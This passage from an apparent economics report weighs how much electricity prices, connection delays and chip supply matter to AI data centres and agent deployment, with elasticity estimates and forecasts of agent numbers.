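| Natural gas for on-site power costs twice as much | 20 | 0.2% |

These percentages are shares of value, so they can't be used as the energy shares of cost in earlier sections. Value is what the owner expects to have left after paying all costs, so it depends on how much customers will pay. With the model's inputs, the site's electricity costs about $53 million a year, or roughly eight days of its opening revenue. A less profitable site with the same power bill would lose a larger share of its value if the electricity price doubled.

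The paper's main finding, that time matters more than power prices, depends on the value of the project. Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. At 6%, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.4 billion today, a loss of $566 million, which is close to the model's $543 million. A less valuable project therefore loses less from delay, while doubling the power price still costs $441 million. Below a project value of about $7.8 billion, doubling the power price would cost more than a year's delay.

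In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, so a fall of roughly 13% in revenue would be enough to bring the value down to $7.8 billion. The ranking of time above power therefore applies to a boom with high chip rents. However, the paper also lists costs of delay that simple discounting misses, such as interest on loans, chips sitting in a warehouse and lost ground against rivals.

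The paper's estimates of the time from approval to first operation in the ten countries include 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. Another year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth, and cutting a year from India's time would move it from fifth to second.

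Speed is only part of the explanation, even on the paper's own numbers. A two-month head start adds little more than 1% to a site's value, so most of the UAE's lead must come from other inputs. In Britain, where industrial power costs about three times the American price, expensive electricity looks like a bigger handicap than delay. Tripling the power price would cut an American site's value by about $880 million, while Britain's ten extra months would cut it by roughly $480 million.

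The timeline estimates are based on about twenty American projects but far fewer elsewhere, and those for India's grid rely heavily on two. The analysis also assumes that a chip earns the same rent in every country. A check found that rental prices in most countries fell within a 10% band, with South Korea 23% higher. Since each 1% change in revenue changes value by about 1.7%, a 10% difference in rent would affect value about four times as much as a doubling of the power price.

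### Paying more for power that comes sooner

Builders who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 18 months to start operating with on-site gas and 30 months with grid power. Starting a year earlier is worth $543 million to a 100-megawatt site. Newkirk and colleagues put power from small gas plants at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a year of it would cost the site about $120–160 million more than grid power.

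Even an owner who bought the generators and threw them away after a year would probably come out ahead. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts the installed cost of most turbines and gas engines at $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt. A site with 100 megawatts of computing needs about 140 megawatts at its peak, so the equipment would cost up to $280 million, plus spares and fuel. In practice, owners keep the generators as backup or rent them instead of buying them.

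Elon Musk's company xAI set the pattern by building a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months with rented, trucked-in turbines and engines. It later put a larger power plant just over the state line in Mississippi because Tennessee couldn't issue permits in time. Meta's plant in Ohio combines five different types of turbine and engine, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as a sign that Meta took whatever it could get on schedule. They find that suppliers with free slots in their order books tend to win contracts, almost regardless of their equipment's fuel efficiency or price.

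One way to estimate the most a builder can sensibly pay for electricity is to find the price per kilowatt-hour that would use up all the rent a megawatt of computing earns. On Epoch AI's figures for load and PUE, a megawatt uses about 7,090 megawatt-hours a year. Nearly all the rent can go to electricity if the chips have already arrived and are waiting for power, but if the builder still has to buy the chips and put up the building, about $7.9 million of the rent has to cover those and the smaller costs.

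| What the megawatt earns | $ million a year | Highest price per kWh, chips already waiting | Highest price per kWh, chips still to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rent, low estimate | 10 | $1.41 | $0.29 |
| Ordinary rent, high estimate | 12 | $1.69 | $0.58 |
| On-demand rent, first year | 24 | $3.38 | $2.27 |
| Large cluster available within months | 50 | $7.05 | $5.94 |

The two ordinary rents come from Pandey and colleagues, and the on-demand figure comes from the Carnegie model. The $50 million is the top of the range in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), which reports that SpaceX offers large clusters within three to five months at $30–50 million per megawatt a year. A customer who pays that instead of $12 million pays a premium of 30 to 60 times the electricity bill to avoid waiting. The premium covers chips and a building as well as power, and all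 three writers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market, so the top figure is best read as a ceiling.

The last column of the table shows where the price of power still matters. Off-grid electricity at 25 to 33 cents is a trivial expense for a builder who can charge $24 million, but it takes the whole profit of one who can charge only $10 million. A small fall in chip rents could make on-site power a bad decision.

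For now, builders are choosing on-site power on a large scale. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid still serves most American data centres, but expects on-site power to supply more than half of each year's new capacity by 2028. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed for over 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in the first months of 2026, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron, and Google, long the most reluctant to use on-site power, is installing 930 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that most operators still plan to move to the grid when they can, because it is cheaper and can supply the largest sites better.

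### Whether power limits how fast AI can grow

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will delay American data centres by months, not years. Decades of flat electricity supply don't prove that the country can't build more, because demand and inflation-adjusted prices have been flat too. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data centre, so a company prepared to buy the chips will pay extra for electricity.

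Epoch AI compares possible power sources with an aggressive forecast of 100 gigawatts of AI demand by 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to build more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then. Solar panels could add the equivalent of 40 gigawatts of steady supply. According to one study, if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, all during the hours when the grid is under most strain, the existing grid could support another 76 gigawatts of demand.

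The margin is smaller than it looks, because the turbine makers sell worldwide and American customers brought in 20–40% of their recent revenue. The same share of 200 gigawatts would be 40–80 gigawatts, of which grid planners would count on about four-fifths. Adding solar and flexible demand brings the total to roughly 150–180 gigawatts, and AI would need well over half of that, in competition with every other buyer. Without flexible demand, the total is 70–100 gigawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 76-gigawatt estimate for flexible demand may be optimistic, and that big technology companies objected when PJM, America's largest grid operator, proposed a scheme of this kind.

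Maryam Cope takes the opposite view in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. Cope proposes that AI capability now grows with available power multiplied by tokens produced per joule, and that power supply limits how fast new computing can start. The evidence includes a warning from ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, that energy use could limit model training.

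"Power times efficiency" describes output when power is the scarce input, but it doesn't show whether power is scarce. If chips were scarcer, output would be the number of chips times their speed. Cope doesn't count how many chips are idle for lack of power or how much power is unused for lack of chips, which would settle the question. In China, at least, chips are the scarcer input.

People usually cite grid queues as evidence that America is short of electricity. Companies in Texas ask for tens of gigawatts for data centres every month, and the state approved just over one gigawatt in the year before Pandey and colleagues wrote. But many requests in grid queues aren't serious. In one Ohio utility's queue of 35 gigawatts, 68% of the requests were for projects without land, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers withdraw two-thirds of requests when they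 have to pay. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America generates enough electricity and that the problem is moving it to the site.

The pace of building so far fits Epoch AI's view better. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But that record tracks only the fastest builders. McKinsey warns that as much as half of the world's data-centre capacity due in 2026 could run late because of permits, grid connections, local opposition and rising power demand. A steady wait of about a year at ordinary sites would look like a binding limit to the people in the queue, even if it didn't slow the leaders much.

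Epoch AI and Cope barely disagree about price. Epoch AI thinks companies will pay whatever power costs, and Cope is mainly concerned with how soon they can get it.

### The Gulf energy shock of 2026

War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel at the end of February 2026. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI reported that gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70% by early April. American prices held steady because the country's export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more of its gas.

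The World Economic Forum (2026) called electricity the main constraint on AI's expansion and thought the crisis would change which countries could power and finance it. Fortune (2026) suggested that Asian countries might have to rethink their AI plans. In *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026), The Star argued that the big American cloud companies were also exposed, because gas supplies about 40% of the power for American data centres. That would require American gas to become more expensive, which had not happened as of April.

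The effect on running costs in the exposed regions was moderate. If power prices rose by the full 70%, Epoch AI's model data centre would cost about 5% more to own, or 9% more if its power had already cost twice the modelled price. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get only 30–40% of their electricity from gas, though gas plants often set the price for all of it. Electricity makes up 1% or 2% of an AI user's bill, so the bill would rise by about 1% if sellers passed the increase on.

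Josh You of Epoch AI expected existing data centres in Europe and Asia to keep running, but thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could lead developers to cancel some planned ones. A rise that large would take a bigger or longer shock than the one in April, or a site that already paid a lot for power. He also thought America might host the cancelled projects instead.

Chip factories were even less exposed to power prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. In You's example, Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 for a GPU that sells for $40,000, and doubling TSMC's power bill would add less than $300 to the $10,000.

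The war did more damage to the Gulf's own data centres, through missile attacks and higher insurance prices. Iran struck Amazon and Oracle sites and threatened OpenAI's campus in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance rose to about $5 million for every $100 million of cover, nineteen times its earlier price. Insuring a whole 100-megawatt site at that rate would cost about $200 million a year, roughly four times its electricity bill. In their milder scenario, with cheaper insurance, a six-month delay and 10% higher construction costs, the UAE falls from 3.5% above the United States to 1.7% below. In a prolonged war it drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

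Higher borrowing costs could have hurt AI companies more than higher power prices. The Information noted that oil has no direct link to building AI, but that expensive oil feeds inflation. Inflation usually brings higher interest rates. On $26 billion of servers paid off over five years, a rise in the interest rate from 7% to 8% adds about $170 million a year, as much as a 29% rise in the power price. The large cloud companies still announced about $725 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to The Asia Group, a consultancy.

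### Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining is a computing business in which the price of power decides where companies locate. Miners run specialised chips that compete to solve a puzzle, and the network pays the winner the same reward anywhere in the world. They need little more than a basic internet connection, have no customers to be near, and can switch off when electricity gets expensive. Electricity is usually their largest running cost. If it were 60% of a miner's total cost (an illustrative figure), halving the price would save 30%, compared with 3.5% for Epoch AI's data centre. Such a miner gains by moving to a remote hydroelectric dam or gas field for cheaper power alone, but an AI company rarely does.

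TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with SemiAnalysis, reports that miners' sites are now valuable to AI companies because they already have approved grid connections, substations and transformers, so a company that converts one skips the queue for a new connection. Some AI data centres will therefore be near cheap power because a miner chose the site years earlier, though their owners may have paid mainly for the connection.

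## How many more agents cheaper power would put to work

Cheaper power puts more agents to work only if sellers pass the saving on and users respond by running more agents. The price elasticity of demand measures that response as the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1% change in price. The number is negative because people buy less when prices rise, but economists often drop the minus sign.

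### Free electricity as a price cut

Suppose electricity became free. The cost of owning Epoch AI's model data centre would fall by 7%. If every seller passed the whole saving on, and the elasticity were the same at every price, then:

> growth in use = (1 − 0.07)^(−elasticity) − 1

Agent use would grow by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.5, 8% at 1 and 16% at 2. The next table adds two higher elasticities and repeats the calculation for users who pay list prices, for whom electricity is only 1% to 4% of the bill.

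| Elasticity | Price falls 7% (owner's cost) | Price falls 4% (top of the range for a user's bill) | Price falls 1% (bottom of the range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4% | +2% | +0.5% |
| 1 | +8% | +4% | +1% |
| 2 | +16% | +9% | +2% |
| 3 | +24% | +13% | +3% |
| 5 | +44% | +23% | +5% |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones for most users. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put the median gross margin on selling model output at 73%. Costs are then 27 cents of each dollar of sales, and electricity, at 7% of costs, is about 2 cents. Companies that host open models add a smaller markup. Erdil found that in 2024 they charged less than twice what they paid to rent the GPUs, so if electricity is 2.5% of the rent, it is at least 1.3% of the token price.

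Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 7% saving from free power equals about ten days of decline, and a 1% saving equals a day and a half. Zhang and colleagues measure a slower fall of 71% a year after adjusting for quality. At their rate, the saving from free power equals three weeks of decline.

In the same data, the average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, because they keep moving to better models. So some of the extra use in the table would come from the same number of agents running on stronger models or working longer.

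### What the demand studies measured

Nearly all the published estimates come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to more than 400 models through one connection. It handles about 2% of the world's tokens, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). Its customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing one line of code. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the model developers' own chat apps, so they are probably more sensitive to price than the average buyer.

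*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied open models, which many companies host at different prices. It used 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each host sold of each model. Comparing all of them on the same day gave a price elasticity of 0.55, but that mixes good models with bad ones. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. The strictest version, which compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for lasting differences between hosts, gave 1.11.

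That is the elasticity for a single host, and it is a poor guide to how many more tokens the world would buy. A petrol station that cuts its prices by 10% sells a lot more petrol, but mostly to drivers who would have filled up elsewhere. Some of the switching on OpenRouter is automatic, because the platform's software sends many requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues think the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimates, and so below 1. They take this as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper resource attracts so much new use that total spending on it rises. They leave open a larger response over years, as firms work out what to use the models for.

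Even the host-level estimate is shaky. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski ran the same three regressions on OpenRouter's own licensed records. The first two gave results similar to the original estimates, at 0.45 and 1.17. The strictest had the wrong sign, with a 1% higher price going with 0.28% *more* use. Its margin of error includes no effect but excludes an elasticity of 1.11. Both teams also used the posted price of fresh input, which is a poor measure of what an agent's user pays when most of the tokens are cached. Demirer and colleagues left the elasticity out of the findings listed in the abstract of their journal version.

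*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026), a usage study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, implies a much lower elasticity of about 0.06. It plots each model's price against its total use, and a 10% lower price goes with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This figure does not belong in the table above because expensive models tend to be better, and their quality hides how much their price reduces their use. The study makes no claim about cause.

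Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of price from that of quality, using weekly data on 261 model versions. They estimated a price coefficient of 0.69, which is close to a version's elasticity when its market share is small. That can't be the full elasticity, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 would earn more by raising its price. An estimate based on sales after sellers changed their own list prices was 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. Estimates inferred from profit margins were 1.4 to 1.9, and the highest estimate from any method was about 2.

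All of these describe customers switching to one version from its rivals. Cheaper power would lower costs for every seller on the same grid, so most of that switching would cancel out. New use would come only from work that nobody was giving to a model before. No study has measured that response directly, but 0.5 to 1 is a reasonable guess for the short run.

Others assume higher values. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), about cryptocurrencies that reward useful computing, tries 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and suggests the true value is above 1. Litowitz and colleagues argue that each tenfold fall in cost enlarges the market more than tenfold, and cite the surge in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), by contrast, argues that hobbyists respond strongly to price but companies that build AI into their products don't,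 so the average response should fall as those companies' share grows. None of these papers measured how demand responds to price.

The recent growth of agents gives a rough upper limit on the price elasticity of agent use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens on OpenRouter as agent tokens if the response ends with a tool call. The total rose from 1.8 trillion in September 2025 to 371 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, about 200 times as many. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2 on Epoch AI's price trend and 4 on the slower one.

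Falling prices almost certainly didn't cause all of the growth in agent use. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025. Then Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, and the share rose every month for a year, to 77%. Token prices were falling both before and after the release, but agents had become more useful.

### Quality, budgets and people's time

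Buyers routinely pay far more than 7% extra for a better model. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Yet closed models took 85% of the money spent on OpenRouter in April 2026, according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a 7% price cut would raise a version's share of sales by about 5%, the same increase it would get from the capability that leading models gain in about a week. Even with a price coefficient of 2, leading models gain enough capability to match the effect of the price cut in under three weeks.

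Budgets also affect how much more companies buy when prices fall. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports companies using up annual AI budgets in months, and cites a survey in which roughly 60% of enterprises said they were throttling their AI spending. A company that spends a fixed budget whatever the price has an elasticity of 1, so if tokens get 2% cheaper, it buys about 2% more of them.

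A company that uses agents may not even notice the saving from free power, because the cost of a single task is so hard to predict. Bai and colleagues asked coding agents to estimate their own token use before starting, and the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. Users also pay when the agent fails. A manager setting a spending cap therefore has to leave a margin much wider than the saving from free power.

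For many jobs the largest cost is a person's time. *From Hype to ROI* models the work of a security operations centre, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. At today's accuracy and prices, most ways of using a language model there lose money. Profit depends mainly on whether the model is accurate enough to work alone, and the model's price is a secondary factor. With the most accurate models, a company can spend 80% to 90% of its yearly operating costs on setting up a fully autonomous system and still be confident of a profit, but only about 10% if it keeps analysts in charge.

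The 66-cent coding task from earlier shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, and that 70% of attempts succeed. Each attempt then costs $5.66, and the company needs 1.43 attempts on average, so a finished task costs $8.09.

| Change | Cost of a finished task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.09 | |
| Free electricity, fully passed on (1.2 cents per attempt) | $8.07 | 0.2% |
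| Success rate rises from 70% to 80% | $7.08 | 13% |
| Checking takes four minutes instead of five | $6.66 | 18% |

### Chips, power and demand as three limits

All of this assumes that computers are free to run the extra agents. Often they aren't. The number of agents running at any time is the smallest of three quantities:

> agents running = the smallest of (chips × agents per chip), (available power × agents per kilowatt) and (agents that users want at the going price)

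When chips or power run short, sellers raise the price until users want only as many agents as the available chips and power can run. To tell what limits the number of agents, we therefore have to measure demand at a price that just covers the sellers' costs.

In the next table, one GPU with its share of the server draws 2 kilowatts, as in Epoch AI's data centre, and runs ten agents at once (an invented figure). The elasticity is 1 and the saving is 7% of the price. The numbers are in millions of agents.

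| What is scarce | Chips allow | Power allows | Users want | Running now | Free electricity | 10% more megawatts | 10% more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Power | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Demand | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When chips are scarce, every chip is already busy, so free power adds no agents except those running on old chips that would otherwise have been retired. The price to users stays the same, and chip owners keep the saving, about $590 million a year for each gigawatt of computing. Litowitz and colleagues project an American AI electricity bill of roughly $23 billion in 2028. If chips were scarce that year and the government paid the whole bill, the owners would gain $23 billion and almost no agents would be added.

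Where a shortage of power limits the number of agents, a lower price per kilowatt-hour would not add any. It might even lengthen the queue for grid connections, since cheap power attracts more applicants for the same megawatts. Another 100 megawatts would run 50,000 more GPUs and, at ten agents each, half a million more agents. A higher price can help bring that power online, because some builders will pay extra for on-site power that arrives sooner. More efficient chips help as well, since using 40% less electricity per agent makes room for two-thirds more agents on the same connection.

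When demand is scarce, chips and power stand idle, and the elasticity calculations apply in full. In the table, free electricity adds 0.4 million agents, but it would add fewer if sellers kept part of the saving.

It is hard to say which limit applies now. A teaching calculator from Stanford compares yearly growth in chip production (45%), memory bandwidth, networks and power (15%), and labels power the bottleneck because it grows slowest. Its makers call it a toy and not a forecast, and it has two problems as evidence. Something that grows slowly isn't scarce if there is already plenty of it. The growth rates for power and chip production also can't be compared directly, because power is measured in watts and chip production in calculations. If chips do 40% more work per kilowatt-hour each year, 15% more power supports 61% more computing, which is faster than the 45% growth in chips.

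Litowitz and colleagues conclude that hardware was the limit in 2024. They estimate that the electricity AI used that year could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for everyone on Earth, while actual output was about 125 per person. The gap can't be spare power, since AI had already used that electricity. Training, idle machines and reading long prompts used some of it, and the estimate of actual output is probably too low.

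The premium that Anthropic and others pay for computing at short notice is better evidence that supply is short. But they rent chips that already have power and a building, so the premium doesn't show which of the three is scarce. In China, the shortage is clearly of chips. In the United States, it varies from site to site, and a company with chips in a warehouse and no grid connection is short of power whatever the national totals are. Cheaper electricity would add few agents in either country at the moment.

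### If agents replace paid labour

The most serious objection to these small numbers is that the elasticities come from software developers buying tokens, while the big market for agents may be work that people now do for wages. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a threshold at which an agent becomes cheap enough to do a job profitably, so each price cut moves more jobs to agents. If a great many jobs are just short of that threshold, a small cut could move a large number of them.

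There is some evidence that agents already replace hiring. Borri and colleagues measured each American company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with the weekly growth in agent tokens, then matched this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The effect came mainly from exposure to closed, expensive models, while exposure to agents that run on much cheaper open models predicted little. So where agents are taking over work, employers seem to choose the most capable ones rather than the cheapest.

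Even if the elasticity were 5, which is higher than the ceiling from the past year's growth, free power would increase the number of agents at work by 5% to 23% at list prices. An increase of 44%, as in the first table, would also require list prices to fall to the owner's cost and enough spare chips and power to run the added agents.

An employer comparing an agent with a worker also considers the full cost of the finished job, including the time spent checking it. Electricity was 0.2% of that cost in the coding example, so even with an elasticity of 10, free power would increase the number of finished tasks by only 2%. If agents become reliable enough that nobody checks them, electricity's share goes back up to 1% to 4%. But agents that good would already have crossed the threshold for most jobs, so cutting their price by a few per cent would change the employer's choice in few cases.

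Supply also caps the response, however eager users are. If the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the computing on offer for each 1% rise in price, then for small changes:

> growth in use ≈ saving as a share of the price × (supply elasticity × demand elasticity) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If cheaper power saves 7%, use grows by about 6% with a demand elasticity of 5 and a supply elasticity of 1. With unlimited demand, it grows by 7%. If chip factories are full and supply barely responds (an elasticity of 0.25, for example), use grows by less than 2%. Supply becomes more elastic over several years as factories expand, but by then the falling cost of AI will have changed prices far more than electricity could.

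The price of power would matter a great deal in a glut of chips, when rents could fall close to running cost. If an hour on a GB200 rented for a running cost of 25 cents (19 of electricity and perhaps 6 of upkeep), halving the price of power would cut the rent to 15.5 cents. Users would then buy 27% more computing at an elasticity of 0.5 and 61% more at an elasticity of 1.

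## Forecasts of how many agents there will be

Published forecasts of agent numbers range from about a million to nearly two billion. Much of that spread comes from counting different things, and some from disagreement about the future. Market researchers count the agents that companies have installed, which may sit idle for most of the day. Researchers who base their forecasts on chips count the agents running at once, or the human workers whose hours those agents could match.

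### Counting installed agents

The market-research firm IDC projects in *Agent Adoption* (2025) that there will be more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. This widely repeated figure includes agents built into office software, standalone agents, and agents that companies build for their own use. IDC expects these agents to take 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of more than $68 billion a year.

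IDC's token figure can't be taken literally. It implies that each agent uses 3,700 tokens a day for 217 actions, or 17 tokens (about a dozen words) per action. In the recorded coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a test of AI chips, an agent reads about 27,000 tokens at each step. IDC's cost figure works out to about $50 per million tokens, more than twice what Anthropic probably charges for Claude Opus 5.5's output. IDC gives the unit as "TeraTokens/Calls", so it may be counting something other than tokens.

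*Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presented the same numbers for IDC in April 2026. By September, agents on OpenRouter were using about 14 trillion tokens a day, according to Borri and colleagues. That is nearly four times what IDC expects for the whole world in 2029, though OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens.

The forecast of a billion agents is harder to check because nobody counts installed agents. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (October 2025) advised companies to prepare for the 1.3 billion agents that IDC had forecast by 2028. But in its December model, IDC forecast fewer agents for 2029, possibly because it changed what it counts.

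According to Smarthumain, Gartner, another market-research firm, forecasts that 33% of business software will include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. This forecast can't be converted into a number of agents, because a program might run anywhere from one agent a day to a million.

If each action is one step of a coding agent, IDC's forecast of a billion installed agents amounts to about 13 million running at any moment. The median step writes about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*. That takes about four seconds at 35 tokens a second, and the agent then waits about a second for its tool. With 217 steps a day, each agent works for 19 minutes a day.

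### Dividing computing by what one agent needs

The other main method divides the computing power available by the amount one agent uses. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, includes two early examples. One is an estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words a second. In the other, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that the training clusters of about 2027 could run millions of copies of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed.

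In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did the division in more detail for Epoch AI. They estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10^25 calculations a day and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. Also taking into account how many messages people send to ChatGPT, they settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step was deciding how many tokens a day's work takes. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% range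 from 400,000 to around 300 million. Their count covers only tasks that AI could already do.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, put the worldwide number of digital employees at 6.8 million five months later. It assumes that each one generates 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second through a 160-hour working month. One of its methods divides the AI companies' combined revenue of about $90 billion a year by the cost of one such employee.

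The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* in April 2025. The group expects a leading company to use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together, they would do as much work as 50 million copies running at human speed.

The highest forecasts come from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also for Epoch AI. They start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use expected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips, in units of Nvidia's GB300 (the successor to the GB200), and multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run. They count each uninterrupted session of a model like those that power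 Claude Code as one agent.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run on the best models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. Customers may not want that many. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Falling prices would narrow that gap.

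The table compares these forecasts by converting each to the number of agents running at once, counting an employee's working hours as a fraction of the whole week.

| Forecast | Number | What counts as one | Running at once | Where electricity enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, December 2025 | Over 1 billion by 2029 | An agent in active use | About 13 million | Only inside the cost of tokens |
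| Denain and colleagues, October 2025 | 7 million, OpenAI alone | A person's working day | About 2 million | Not at all, because the chips already have power |
| 01.me, March 2026 | 6.8 million, worldwide | A person's working month | About 1.5 million | Only inside token prices, in the revenue method |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 1 million at one company, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million | As a result, calculated from the chips |
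| Li and Bye, October 2026 | 33–171 million on chips shipped through 2027 | A session that never stops | 33–171 million | As a possible delay in building data centres |

Li and Bye's caveat about delays could matter a good deal. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, which would draw about 66 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server. Epoch AI forecasts 20 to 30 gigawatts for American sites by late 2027. That implies perhaps 27 to 40 gigawatts worldwide, since the United States hosts about three-quarters of AI computing, and would power about half the chips. This is a rough check, because newer chips may need less power for the same memory.

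### Forecasts of tokens instead of agents

Some forecasters project token use rather than the number of agents. Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 46 billion a second. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) reports a forecast of 317 billion a second by 2030, up from 5 billion now.

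An agent that writes 35 tokens a second and reads 25 for each one it writes handles about 910 tokens a second. If agents accounted for all the traffic, Goldman Sachs' forecast would mean 50 million agents running at once in 2030, and the other forecast would mean nearly 350 million, compared with 5 or 6 million today. If agents reread longer histories, each would use more tokens, so the same traffic would mean fewer agents.

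Goldman Sachs' starting point already looks low. Its forecast of 24-fold growth to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Goldman Sachs may be counting fewer providers.

### One gigawatt, converted into agents

One gigawatt of power for computing equipment supports about 6,900 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks at 145 kilowatts each, or some 500,000 chips. The number of agents they can run is:

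> agents running at once = racks × tokens written per second per rack ÷ tokens written per second per agent

Epoch AI estimates that one of these racks can generate 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It first calculated 640,000 from the chips' specifications, then lowered the figure to fit 111 benchmark runs. At that rate, a gigawatt of racks would generate 2.76 billion tokens a second.

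Epoch AI estimates that the output of all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips falls by 70% when the input is 25,000 tokens, about the average for a coding agent, and by 97.5% when it is 128,000. The next table applies those reductions to the gigawatt. Its outer columns use Denain and colleagues' lowest and highest figures for a working day, and the middle column uses the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept.

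| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | 8 tokens a second per agent | 35 tokens a second per agent | 278 tokens a second per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 330 million | 79 million | 10 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 99 million | 24 million | 3 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 8 million | 2 million | 0.25 million |

The same building could run anywhere from 250,000 to 330 million agents. The middle cell, 24 million, is the most reasonable guess for coding agents on a large open model. The bottom row is probably too low, because Epoch AI's model treats every request as new, with no prefix caching.

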